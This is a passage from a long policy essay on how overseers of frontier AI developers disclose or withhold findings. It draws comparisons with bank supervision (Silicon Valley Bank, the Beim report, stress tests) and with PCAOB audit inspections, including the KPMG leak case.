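OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI's head of frontier assurances said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and praised the choice of assessors. He concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge, even if it plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord.

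The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, even though it has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can fairly answer that this is a pilot, and Transluce expects a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

The critics knew about the approved list, the rule on conversations and the ban on internal-only results because the assessors were free to describe their terms. Nobody could have had the same argument about CAISI, because its agreements with developers, some of them the same companies, remain unpublished. Outsiders can't say whether its testers have better or worse access than Transluce.

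### Conclusions without evidence, and records without contents

Brundage and colleagues see nothing wrong in principle with a public conclusion that rests on private evidence, because independent auditors in other industries routinely publish such conclusions. Under their proposal, the public would get a summary or a redacted version of an AI audit. The company's executives and board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the whole report. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the company, and a separate body could revoke their accreditation.

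Readers can't inspect the evidence, so the proposal defines four assurance levels that would show how much weight to put on the conclusion. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter, but the top two levels aren't yet technically feasible.

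In the example, a clean report at the lowest level might mean only that the developer's own test records looked fine. At the next level, auditors would rely less on the company's statements and look at the organisation more broadly, so they would be more likely to find the April warning. The label would help even readers who never see the evidence, but it wouldn't reveal whether the auditor had found the warning and agreed to leave it out.

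Rosenbacke and colleagues start from the company's decision instead of the assessor's report. Before anyone acts on an important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether it could still reverse course. It would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would read a summary stating that the record exists, who was responsible for the decision, whether anybody challenged it, and what happened. The company would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld from the summary, and it would disclose the names of those who objected only to the supervisor.

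The delayed repair would then have been on record in April, two months before any assessor arrived. The public summary might state that a named manager had postponed work on a safeguard after a written warning, with the technical details withheld until August. Apollo's rule on conversations couldn't keep this hidden, because the engineer's memory would no longer be the only evidence.

The proposal depends on the company admitting that it has made a decision. A manager who leaves the repair off next month's list may never create a record, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the definition has to be wide enough to catch decisions made well before a release. But a definition that is too wide would produce thousands of records that nobody reads.

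The proposed rule that officials may classify a record's content but never its existence would also cover defence and intelligence programmes that use frontier AI. In a few cases, a record's existence alone would presumably give something away, for instance by showing that an agency stopped using a particular model on a particular day. Delaying disclosure by some months would deal with most of these cases. For ordinary testing, disclosing that a record exists seems to do very little harm, and it would let outsiders ask about decisions that an overseer had not explained.

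### When the assessor is a government

An overseer could copy most of these terms into its own agreements. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government page, argues that general reporting principles can apply to all kinds of evaluators, but accepts that evaluators disclose differently because their positions and interests differ. Three of these differences seem important for governments.

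Government assessors differ from private ones partly because records law applies to them. No outsider has a general right to see what METR removed from a report on Anthropic. If CAISI wrote the same report, anyone could request the removed material under FOIA and challenge a refusal in court, although the ruling on the FAA's Boeing files suggests that they might not get much.

A government tester's findings can also be classified, which could keep the 18 misses secret even if the developer had agreed to let the tester publish them. Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so it could apply to a CAISI report but normally not to a report that METR wrote for a developer about the same test.

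The state may also have its own reasons to cut a passage. It may be using the model itself, or may want to exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it. It may prefer not to embarrass a company it holds up as a national success, or not to reveal that its testers cleared the model in March. Amodei's rule against removing unfavourable findings was written for a developer, and a government version would have to bar officials from removing findings unfavourable to the government.

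The company and the government would thus both edit a government report, with different motives, so the report should show which of them asked for each cut. The exemption marks that FOIA requires give some indication of whether a company or the government wanted a deletion. An overseer could add such marks when it first publishes a report, without waiting for a request or a lawsuit.

Overseers that rely on voluntary access, such as CAISI and Britain's institute, are in much the same bargaining position as a private assessor. They can now cite a precedent, since a company that lets Apollo Research tell the public what it withheld would find it awkward to refuse a government the same right. The EU's AI Office has less need to bargain because it has the power to demand documents.

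METR's practice is harder to transfer to government overseers. METR assesses whether Anthropic's redactions are justified, but an overseer that called the redactions in its own report justified would be vouching for itself, and a captured overseer would say the same. Someone else would have to read the full and redacted versions and judge whether the missing passages matter.

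## Bank supervision: findings revealed after the failure

Bank examiners have long had the kind of access that AI developers are only starting to give embedded assessors. At the largest American banks, permanent teams of examiners read internal records, question staff and press managers to change practices that no rule forbids. Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two Wharton School professors, proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* that a new government body supervise companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in much the same way. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post attacking the proposal, quotes its claim that bank supervision offers "the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs".

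Peter Wills argues for supervision at length in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, but accepts that supervisors hold real power, at times with limited accountability. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a shorter essay that draws on Wills's work, argues that banking is a more informative comparison than nuclear power, but highlights regulatory capture as a common problem with this kind of oversight.

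Secrecy makes that problem hard to measure. Bank supervisors guard their findings more closely than most American agencies outside national security do, and outsiders usually see those findings only after a bank has failed.

### Records that belong to the overseer

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They use the term "confidential supervisory information" for examination reports, ratings, correspondence with a bank, and their own internal memos about the bank. An examination report remains the agency's property even when the bank holds a copy. The bank may not publish the report or tell depositors its rating, even a good one. The OCC warns in its rules that unauthorised disclosure can lead to prosecution under the law against stealing government property.

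The best-known confidential finding in bank supervision is the CAMELS rating. Examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and then give it an overall score. A bad score can raise the bank's insurance premiums and require it to get approval for new directors, but its customers and shareholders are never told the score.

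A banking agency owns the secret and needs nobody's consent to reveal it, yet the agencies publish very little.

These rules also silence the company, which in theory should remove the pressure towards leniency that Leaver describes. But Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains that an aggrieved bank can still complain to the examiners' superiors or to a friendly member of Congress. Outsiders do not learn when examiners have been too lenient. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor, led the Federal Reserve's work on supervision as a governor from 2009 to 2017, so he writes from long experience but is also judging a system he helped to run.

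FOIA's Exemption 8 covers anything contained in or related to reports on the examination, operation or condition of a financial institution, if an agency that supervises such institutions produced or used the reports. Unlike Exemption 4, it doesn't depend on whether the company kept the information private. The D.C. Circuit read Exemption 8 very broadly in *Consumers Union v. Heimann* in 1978, and two years later applied it to a bank that had already closed. So even after a bank fails, the public sees its file only if someone in government chooses to release it.

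### Candour and bank runs

The judges in the 1978 case found that the exemption was meant to protect frank dealings between banks and examiners and to keep an examiner's criticism from frightening depositors.

Candour matters to AI overseers for the same reasons it matters to bank examiners. Even Hagerty (2026), a Republican senator who wants looser rules, told the agencies that some confidentiality "facilitates candid engagement". Tarullo adds that if agencies published more, examiners might put less in writing and deal with banks informally. That would be a serious loss, because inquiries rely on written records. Still, bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, so they depend on goodwill mainly for explanations and early warnings.

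The second purpose, preventing bank runs, is specific to banking. A bank lends or invests most of the money it takes in and can't repay every depositor at once. If depositors heard that examiners had downgraded a bank, each would want to withdraw before the others, and their withdrawals could bring down a bank that might otherwise have recovered.

Depositors who withdraw their money after hearing about a bank's problems can make the bank fail, but customers who switch to a competitor after hearing that an AI model helped testers break into a network don't make the model any more dangerous. The developer loses revenue, which is an ordinary commercial harm. The nearest equivalent to a bank run is a rush by attackers to exploit a flaw, and delaying publication briefly for repairs removes most of that risk. If AI overseers adopted banking's rules, they would be adopting a degree of secrecy that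 is justified partly by a danger the AI industry doesn't have.

Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent bank runs either. Tarullo cites the economist Gary Gorton's account, in which depositors ignore a bank's health until something alarms them, then withdraw their money without waiting for the facts.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served start-ups and technology companies and quadrupled in size within a few years. It put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. The rules for banks of its size let it ignore those losses when calculating its capital, as long as it didn't sell the bonds. According to Tarullo, it reported equity of $15 billion at the end of 2022, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion. Accounts that were not fully insured held 94% of its deposits, compared with about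 45% across the industry.

On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. Regulators closed it that morning.

Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, which are examiners' written notices of problems to fix. That was triple the average for similar banks, according to a summary by CCUL, a trade body for credit unions. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also concluded that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did find.

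The Federal Reserve released more than two dozen confidential documents with the review. Readers can use them to compare what an outsider could have known before the collapse with what the overseer had on file.

| Subject | What an outsider could find out | What the overseer's file added |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on bonds | Bank analysts knew that they were very large | Few signs that examiners understood how serious they were |
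| Flight risk | Most deposits were uninsured | The bank had fallen short in its own liquidity test in July 2022 |
| Management | The bank's own account of itself | Examiners had cut its management rating to "fair" and found its governance deficient |
| Risk models | Almost nothing | When the models gave bad results, the bank changed their assumptions |
| Action by the overseer | Nothing | 31 open findings and an unfinished enforcement action |

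A careful reader of the bank's accounts could have seen most of its problems, but not what the overseer was doing about them. Outsiders have no equivalent of those accounts for an unreleased AI model.

The file shows several delays. The bank argued that its shortfall in the July test was "operational" and not real, and examiners seem to have accepted this, since they took no action. The Federal Reserve began work on an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not completed it when the bank failed the following March, according to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, a news article that cites Congress's auditors. Examiners also planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed first. Tarullo writes that it is hard to imagine a redder flag than the changed model assumptions.

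### What the released file could not settle

The documents show that supervision was weak, but they are consistent with several explanations. The Federal Reserve's inspector general noted that the examiners who had covered the bank while it was smaller lacked expertise. The FDIC blamed staff shortages and inexperience for similar mistakes at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. Barr's review added that a policy shift from the top had weakened supervision. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* ranks that conclusion among the review's most interesting and its vaguest.

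There were also grounds to suspect capture. The bank's chief executive sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, whose staff examined the bank, until the day it failed. The chief executive had also lobbied Congress for lighter rules on mid-sized banks. But bankers on those boards have no role in supervision, and neither fact shows that the bank sought or received leniency from its examiners. The 31 findings are evidence against capture, because examiners who wanted to please the bank would be unlikely to have issued so many, though they could have issued them and then let the bank ignore them.

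To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what examiners told one another. The Federal Reserve mostly released what it had sent to the bank. Tarullo found very little on internal discussions, and often could not tell whether an examiner had raised a valid concern and a superior had overruled it. The evidence therefore falls well short of the test Carpenter and Moss set for capture, but it can't rule capture out.

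Tarullo doubts the usual explanations based on capture. Banks want to hire rigorous people, so an examiner who hopes to work for one has reason to be demanding, and one study found that banks recruit examiners mostly for their expertise. In his own explanation, well-meaning agency leaders can't watch every examiner, so they issue a list of priorities. An examiner who works through the list is safe, but one who pursues a danger that isn't on it may run out of time for the listed items, or may recommend action that superiors refuse to take. If the bank hears of the refusal, it may stop listening to that examiner.

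Over the years Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether they worried about being blamed if their bank failed. They generally answered that a failure seemed unlikely and distant, whereas they would face immediate consequences for ignoring their leaders' priorities. Examiners who work through a list of those priorities can raise many minor complaints and still miss the largest danger. This is consistent with what happened at Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners focused on how the bank managed its liquidity instead of how much it had. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make examiners also assess financial indicators and future risks. This explanation rests partly on informal conversations, though, and a captured examiner would also find a checklist convenient.

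Hindsight can also make a bank's count of open findings look like a clearer warning than it was. Suppose 20 banks had 30 or more open findings and one of them failed. To a depositor, a count that high would have meant a 5% chance of failure, which is worrying but far from a prediction. These figures are invented, and outsiders can't replace them with real ones because the other banks' counts are still secret.

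Examiners look better in research on larger samples of banks. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, reports that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail, and that early intervention lowers the cost of closing them. Most such studies come from researchers at the banking agencies, who can use confidential ratings, so independent economists can't easily repeat them. The studies may still be right, but most of the evidence that bank supervision works depends on data that the supervisors control.

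Banking has one safeguard that AI overseers could copy. Since 1991, when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund a material amount, now more than $50 million, the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank has had to investigate. Investigators can read the confidential file and interview the examiners, and they publish a report whether or not the agency's leaders want one. A similar law could require an inquiry whenever a model that a government had tested later caused serious harm. The law would need to define serious harm carefully, because harm from a model is often harder to measure than a loss to an insurance fund.

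### The Beim report and the Segarra recordings

Better evidence of deference comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed staff and reported that people feared contradicting their bosses and that the search for consensus weakened warnings. Some staff thought that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One recalled seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The report recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if they proved disruptive.

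The New York Fed did not formally adopt or publish the report at the time. It became public because the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis included the draft among its documents.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, and lost the job after seven months. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released parts of the recordings in September 2014. Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said that superiors had pressed for a softer finding.

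Another recording concerned a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander meet a capital requirement. A senior New York Fed official considered the deal legal but shady. After examiners met with Goldman to question it about the deal, one of them worried that criticism might discourage Goldman from volunteering information. This is the usual candour argument, but here an official used it as a reason to go easy on a company in private. Testers at CAISI lack the legal powers that examiners had over Goldman, so they have more reason to worry about a company's goodwill.

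The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for poor performance. Segarra sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2014 because the guidance Goldman had allegedly breached was not a law or regulation covered by the whistleblower statute. The judge did not decide who was right about Goldman. In November 2014, the Federal Reserve's board in Washington announced a review of whether dissenting views reached the people who make decisions about the largest banks.

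Listeners heard only a small part of the recordings, and a cautious tone in a meeting doesn't prove that the final decision was lenient. Beim interviewed staff just after a disaster, when they had reason to blame the culture or their bosses. Even so, this evidence bears more directly on capture than the Silicon Valley Bank file does, because it records what supervisors said to one another.

The New York Fed also did not plan either disclosure. One depended on a congressional commission releasing documents, and the other on an employee making secret recordings. An employee who secretly recorded a classified AI test could go to prison.

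### Stress tests: results in public, methods in private

The Federal Reserve does publish one major judgement about individual banks. In spring 2009, with the banking system in trouble, officials estimated how much the 19 largest would lose in a deeper recession and released the results for each bank. Ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. A 2010 law required the Federal Reserve to run these stress tests regularly and publish a summary. The summary estimates how much each tested bank would lose on each kind of loan in a hypothetical crisis and how low its capital would fall, but the loan files and CAMELS ratings stay secret.

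The 2009 stress test results identified banks that were short of capital, but no run followed, partly because the Treasury had promised to provide the capital if investors would not. People learned on the same day how large the shortfalls were and how they would be filled.

Economists have studied whether investors learned anything from the stress tests. *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, by Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, found that investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would fall short in 2009, but not by how much. Share prices fell further at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner found larger price movements and heavier trading when the results of later tests came out, especially in the shares of riskier banks. They found no sign that investors had stopped doing their own research.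 Two of those three economists worked at the New York Fed, but they used market data that anyone can check.

Stress test results may become less informative as banks get used to the test. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both years.

For years the Federal Reserve kept the details of its stress-test models private. Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture". If banks knew exactly how the official model worked, they could copy it and neglect their own, and a single error would then expose them all to the same danger. They could also buy more of the assets that the model wrongly treated as safe. AI developers who had the government's test questions might likewise stop looking for dangers that the test left out.

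Banks complained that they couldn't prepare for a test they couldn't see, and the Federal Reserve has largely conceded. In December 2024, citing changes in administrative law, it announced plans to seek public comment on its models and scenarios, and it has since released both. Tarullo says this gives banks an early look at the test. It also lets outside experts look for errors that the Federal Reserve's own staff might have missed for years. Publishing results, as the Federal Reserve did from 2009, gives the public much of what it needs, with far less risk of copying than publishing the models.

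Published test results still reveal only the dangers that the test covers. Silicon Valley Bank was not due for its first stress test until 2024, and the severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall. An AI overseer could likewise publish accurate scores on hacking tests that don't cover the next problem to arise.

Under international rules known as Pillar 3, banks also publish standard tables about their risks. Mehta uses these tables as a template for reports on AI developers' internal systems, because they specify what a company must report without dictating its methods or exposing its trade secrets. The AI reports would go to a government coordinator, whereas Pillar 3 reports are public.

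### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The FDIC proposed loosening its secrecy rules on June 30, 2026, and the OCC did the same on August 5, mostly in ways that banks want. According to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026), banks could share supervisory information without prior approval with service providers, possible merger partners and others who sign a confidentiality agreement. The OCC would add trade associations and other non-profit groups, partly to encourage research, and would drop the warning about prosecution. It would also stop treating a document that a bank creates for its own business as supervisory information merely because examiners have seen it.

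In January, Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a review of the Fed's rules (ABA Banking Journal, *Bowman*, 2026). She wants to help banks fight fraud and to reduce the potential for "supervisory abuse".

Hagerty's letter gives two examples of alleged abuse. The FDIC had told banks to pause cryptocurrency services in confidential letters that the banks could not publish. The FDIC released the letters only in February 2025, under new leadership. In 2022, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City cited confidentiality when refusing to tell a senator why the bank had revoked a company's access to the Fed's payment system. Regulators had some reason to be cautious about crypto, since Signature Bank relied heavily on crypto customers before it failed. But if they wanted banks out of a lawful business, they should have had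 to defend that policy in public.

Hagerty would let banks decide whether to show supervisory information to members of Congress. A bank would use that freedom when examiners had been harsh, but would never volunteer a letter showing that they had been lenient. Congress would hear far more about overreach than about leniency, which is already the imbalance that Tarullo describes. A fairer rule would also let a legislator or an independent reviewer ask for files that the bank would prefer to keep confidential.

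Both the FDIC and the OCC also propose to open most records after 25 years. A historian could read a 2022 letter to Silicon Valley Bank in 2047. That is an improvement on permanent secrecy, and the technical details in similar records about AI labs would be worthless to a competitor long before 25 years had passed. But most of the officials responsible would have retired by then, so the prospect of disclosure would do little to keep them honest.

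The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) describes new security procedures, such as reviewing the most sensitive material at the bank instead of moving it onto government computers. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies will also tell banks about a data compromise within 72 hours. On-site review makes theft harder, and AI developers will surely ask for it too. But it may leave a FOIA requester or a later investigator with only the examiner's notes. Overseers could limit this loss of records by requiring the company to preserve whatever examiners looked at.

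Meanwhile the agencies have eased supervision. The Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%, according to an October 2025 report that Tarullo cites, and its leaders have told examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of a bank's internal processes. Since November 2025, a large bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity has been able to count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company might well have qualified under that rule in 2022. In May 2026 regulators also proposed to overhaul the CAMELS system, and Bloomberg's *US Regulators Propose Reshaping Secret Bank Ratings Process* (2026) predicted that lenders would welcome the change.

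Some of these changes address fair complaints about nitpicking, which Tarullo shares. But outsiders can't tell whether the "processes" that examiners now give less weight to include checking the models that banks use to estimate their losses. Tarullo calls such changes a potential "stealth deregulation", because leaders can weaken oversight through instructions to staff without changing a published rule or asking for public comment. An overseer of AI labs could do the same by telling testers to spend two days on each model instead of ten.

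### Examiners inside AI companies

Conti-Brown and Werbach argue that banks are too complex for legislation alone, too important to leave to the market, and too changeable for one-time approval. All three points apply to frontier developers. A model that was safe in March may get new tools in April, and an examiner on the premises would notice sooner than an office that waits for a filing. Conti-Brown and Werbach would fund the supervisor through fees on the industry. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily politics.

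*Experts Everywhere* objects that foreign spies would steal what AI companies share with the government, that officials leak, and that bank examiners missed the basic mistakes that brought down several banks. The objection about spying is serious, though on-site review would partly address it. The bank examiners' failures are a reason to expect less from examiners, but not to do without them.

The proposal's weaker point may be that the supervisor's leaders would depend on the president. Congress gave the banking agencies their own income and some independence because politicians like easy credit in good times and regret it after a crash. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to apply to the FDIC and the OCC, and expects their leaders to follow the White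 House's wishes more closely as a result. An AI supervisor built this way would have examiners inside every leading company, and the president could fire its chief over findings the examiners made or declined to make.

Banking history also suggests that access achieves little without moderate penalties. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervision began as an agreement among the banks themselves and became binding law only later. In Tarullo's account, federal examiners could threaten to close a bank from 1863, but closure was usually too drastic to use. In 1966 Congress let the agencies order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and in 1978 it added fines. The export order that took two Anthropic models away from every customer in June 2026 resembles the threat to close a bank. An examiner who could order an AI company to fix one safeguard within 30 days would have less reason to choose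 between staying silent and forcing a shutdown.

An AI supervisor could publish an order to fix a flaw, along with its date and whether the company complied, without disclosing the flaw itself. Banking agencies already publish most of their formal enforcement orders, but they had none to publish about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses because the Federal Reserve was still preparing one when the bank collapsed. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, the Federal Reserve chose which documents about its own mistakes to release, and the FDIC did not release its equivalent papers on Signature. An AI supervisor should not be the only one to decide which records of its own mistakes become public.

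## Audit firms and nuclear plants: two ways to divide secret from public findings

Bank examiners keep secret almost everything they write about a bank, but two other American inspection systems publish part of what they find. The board that inspects audit firms withholds its broadest criticisms of a firm for at least a year, then publishes those the firm has failed to address. The government publishes its inspection reports on nuclear plants, while an industry-run institute reviews the same plants in private.

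### Two-part reports on audit firms

Companies that sell shares to the public hire audit firms to check their accounts. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect those firms. The board is a non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints its members and approves its budget. The board inspects firms with 100 or more public clients every year and the rest at least every three years.

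Part I of each report describes audits in which the firm didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion of the client's accounts. It names the audit firm but not the client. *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, describes leaving out clients' names as one of the board's own early decisions.

Part II contains the board's criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as its supervision and training. The law forbids the board to publish any criticism that the firm addresses to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. If the board decides that the firm hasn't done this, the firm can ask the SEC for a review, which is also secret, according to PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*. The board publishes the criticism only if the firm doesn't ask for a review or the SEC doesn't object.

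Suppose inspectors find that auditors accepted a bank's estimate of its bad loans without testing it. Part I would describe the failure without naming the bank. If the inspectors also found that partners routinely discouraged staff from questioning clients, that criticism would go into Part II, and the public would never see it if the firm fixed the problem in time.

The rule gives firms a good reason to fix problems. But if nothing is published after a year, outsiders can't tell whether the firm fixed everything, the board accepted a poor repair, or the SEC is still considering an appeal. A firm can also keep a criticism secret by persuading the board that a cheap repair is good enough. If publication would cost the firm 10 units, a proper repair 6 and a plausible half-measure 2, the firm will choose the half-measure unless it expects the board to reject it. The public doesn't see how the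 board makes that judgement.

### Deloitte's criticisms, from 2007 to 2011

The board first published this kind of criticism of a large firm, Deloitte & Touche, in October 2011, four years after the inspection.

| Date | What happened | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| March to November 2007 | Inspectors visited 18 of Deloitte's US offices | Nothing |
| 2008 | The board issued its report, and the 12 months began | Descriptions of deficient audits, without clients' names |
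| 2009 | The 12 months ended | Nothing new |
| 2009 to 2011 | The board judged Deloitte's repairs, and Deloitte could appeal to the SEC | Nothing new |
| October 2011 | The board reissued the 2008 report | Eight more pages, criticising Deloitte's quality controls |

The inspectors had found too many cases in which the auditors' only evidence for an important number was the views of the client's own managers. They suspected that Deloitte's culture tolerated this. Compliance Week reported that the inspectors also criticised Deloitte's supervision, its training and its auditing of income tax. Deloitte's American partners wouldn't hear about problems at a foreign affiliate unless a regulator in the affiliate's country had raised them.

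These are serious criticisms, and investors could have used them in 2008. By 2011 Deloitte had a new chief executive, who said the firm had been investing in improvements. Readers learned that Deloitte hadn't done enough by the end of the 12 months in 2009, but the board warned that publication showed nothing about what the firm had done since. According to Cooley's *PCAOB Eviscerates Deloitte*, the board's 2010 report on the firm cited problems with 15 audits, but the report's section on quality controls was still confidential.

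The board also declined to explain the long gap after the deadline. It may have needed the time to check Deloitte's repairs carefully, or Deloitte may have appealed to the SEC. The board may also have been reluctant to embarrass a large firm for the first time. An outsider could have worked out which explanation was right with little more than the dates of the board's decision and any appeal.

The board published later criticisms more readily. It released criticisms of PwC and then Ernst & Young, as Accounting Today's *PCAOB Exposes Further Problems with Ernst & Young Audits* reported. Deloitte and Grant Thornton had criticisms published four years in a row, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues*. By then the board was evidently willing to carry out its threat to publish, but the repeated failures suggest that the threat didn't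 worry the firms much. Large companies have only a few audit firms to choose from, so a criticised firm is unlikely to lose most of its clients.

### What publication did to clients and audits

Publication should improve audits partly by driving clients away from bad auditors. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, looked for this effect in 545 of the board's early reports, which listed 731 weaknesses in the firms' audits. Firms with more weaknesses than expected didn't lose market share. Under the system the board replaced, audit firms reviewed one another and published an overall grade and any problems with quality controls. Clients moved away from firms with bad grades. Lennox and Pittman concluded that clients had relied on the information the board now withheld, so the public knew less about audit firms than before. The old system was seriously flawed, though, because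 firms chose their own reviewers and were more likely to replace one who had given them a bad grade.

Clients don't seem to react much when the board publishes Part II either. *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information* (Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich, 2018) compared how the market shares of criticised firms and other firms changed around publication. It found no reaction after allowing for changes in the previous year. But firms criticised for poor management had already lost market share between the end of the 12 months and publication. Clients had apparently learned about the criticisms privately, as the rules let a firm tell its clients' audit committees what the inspectors found. If so, the secrecy mainly affected investors and others who weren't the firm's clients.

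The deadline may have more effect than publication. *No news is bad news* (Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau, 2018) studied the largest firms from 2007 to 2015 and measured changes from the earliest date on which the board could have published Part II. After that date, clients' accounts became more reliable and the firms' fees fell, although the releases came one to four years late. This fits the idea that firms improved because they feared publication. But the board had also disciplined Deloitte over a separate matter in December 2007, and *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs* (2015) found that this order reduced the firm's fees and its ability to keep clients. The two effects are hard to separate.

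Drake, Goldman and Lusch (2016), in *Do Income Tax-Related Deficiencies in Publicly Disclosed PCAOB Part II Reports*, found that Deloitte's clients began to set aside more for tax benefits they might not be able to use and for tax claims they might lose. In later years, their figures were similar to those of other large firms' clients. Because this change was in the area the inspectors had criticised, it is better evidence that Deloitte fixed the problem than a fall in fees is.

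The strongest evidence that inspections work comes from the board's confidential data. Daniel Aobdia, an economist the board hired, examined the data for 2003 to 2013. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) reports that when inspectors criticised an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the following year than on clients whose audits the board hadn't inspected. Partners' hours rose by 20%. Two years later, fewer of these clients had to correct their accounts. The extra partner time suggests that the findings weren't mostly about paperwork, as firms had complained.

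After an audit passed, as 72% did, the firm spent fewer hours on it and the quality of its work fell. An AI developer whose model passes a government test might relax in the same way, which is a reason to make some tests unpredictable. In *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies*, a separate study of confidential data, Aobdia found that firms with more of the problems described in Part II did worse audits, so the secret half of the report contains information that investors could use. Outsiders can't repeat either study without the board's data, although Kellogg says the board had no power to suppress results it disliked.

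### How KPMG obtained the inspection plans

Some information about inspections has to stay secret, and the board failed to protect it. In 2014 its inspectors judged 54% of the KPMG audits they examined deficient, according to *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, by McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues. KPMG's responses included rewarding teams that passed inspection and hiring people from the board.

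One of those recruits, a supervisor, took confidential inspection material to KPMG in 2015. An inspector who was still at the board passed on more before also joining the firm. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleges that a third employee then leaked plans for future inspections while looking for a job at KPMG. Senior partners used these plans to have staff review the papers for at least seven bank audits that the board was about to inspect. The firm revised some audit papers after giving its opinion on the accounts, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). KPMG admitted the facts and paid the $50 million penalty.

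This case shows how the prospect of a job can corrupt an overseer's staff, but it isn't good evidence that KPMG had captured the board. The board was failing about half of the firm's inspected audits, and a firm with friendly inspectors wouldn't need to steal their plans. The leak made the board's published results less reliable, because readers couldn't know that KPMG had prepared some of the papers specially. The board doesn't seem to have discovered the leak itself, since someone inside KPMG reported it to the firm's leaders in February 2017.

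AI overseers face the same danger, since developers would gain from seeing the test questions early and often want to hire the testers. The law may do little to deter leaks. According to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024), judges threw out fraud convictions in the KPMG case after an appeals court ruled in another case that confidential regulatory information isn't "property" under the wire fraud law. An AI overseer whose test plans aren't classified would probably need a specific law against leaking them, and rules that bar staff from working on a company's tests while seeking a job there.

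The trial also revealed the names of some clients whose audits the board had inspected. McKenna and colleagues found that these clients were more likely than before to leave KPMG over the next two years, while KPMG's clients in general were not. This suggests that revealing names matters more than publishing anonymous findings. However, the clients may have left because KPMG had tampered with the papers for their audits rather than because their names were public.

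### A sudden improvement in 2026

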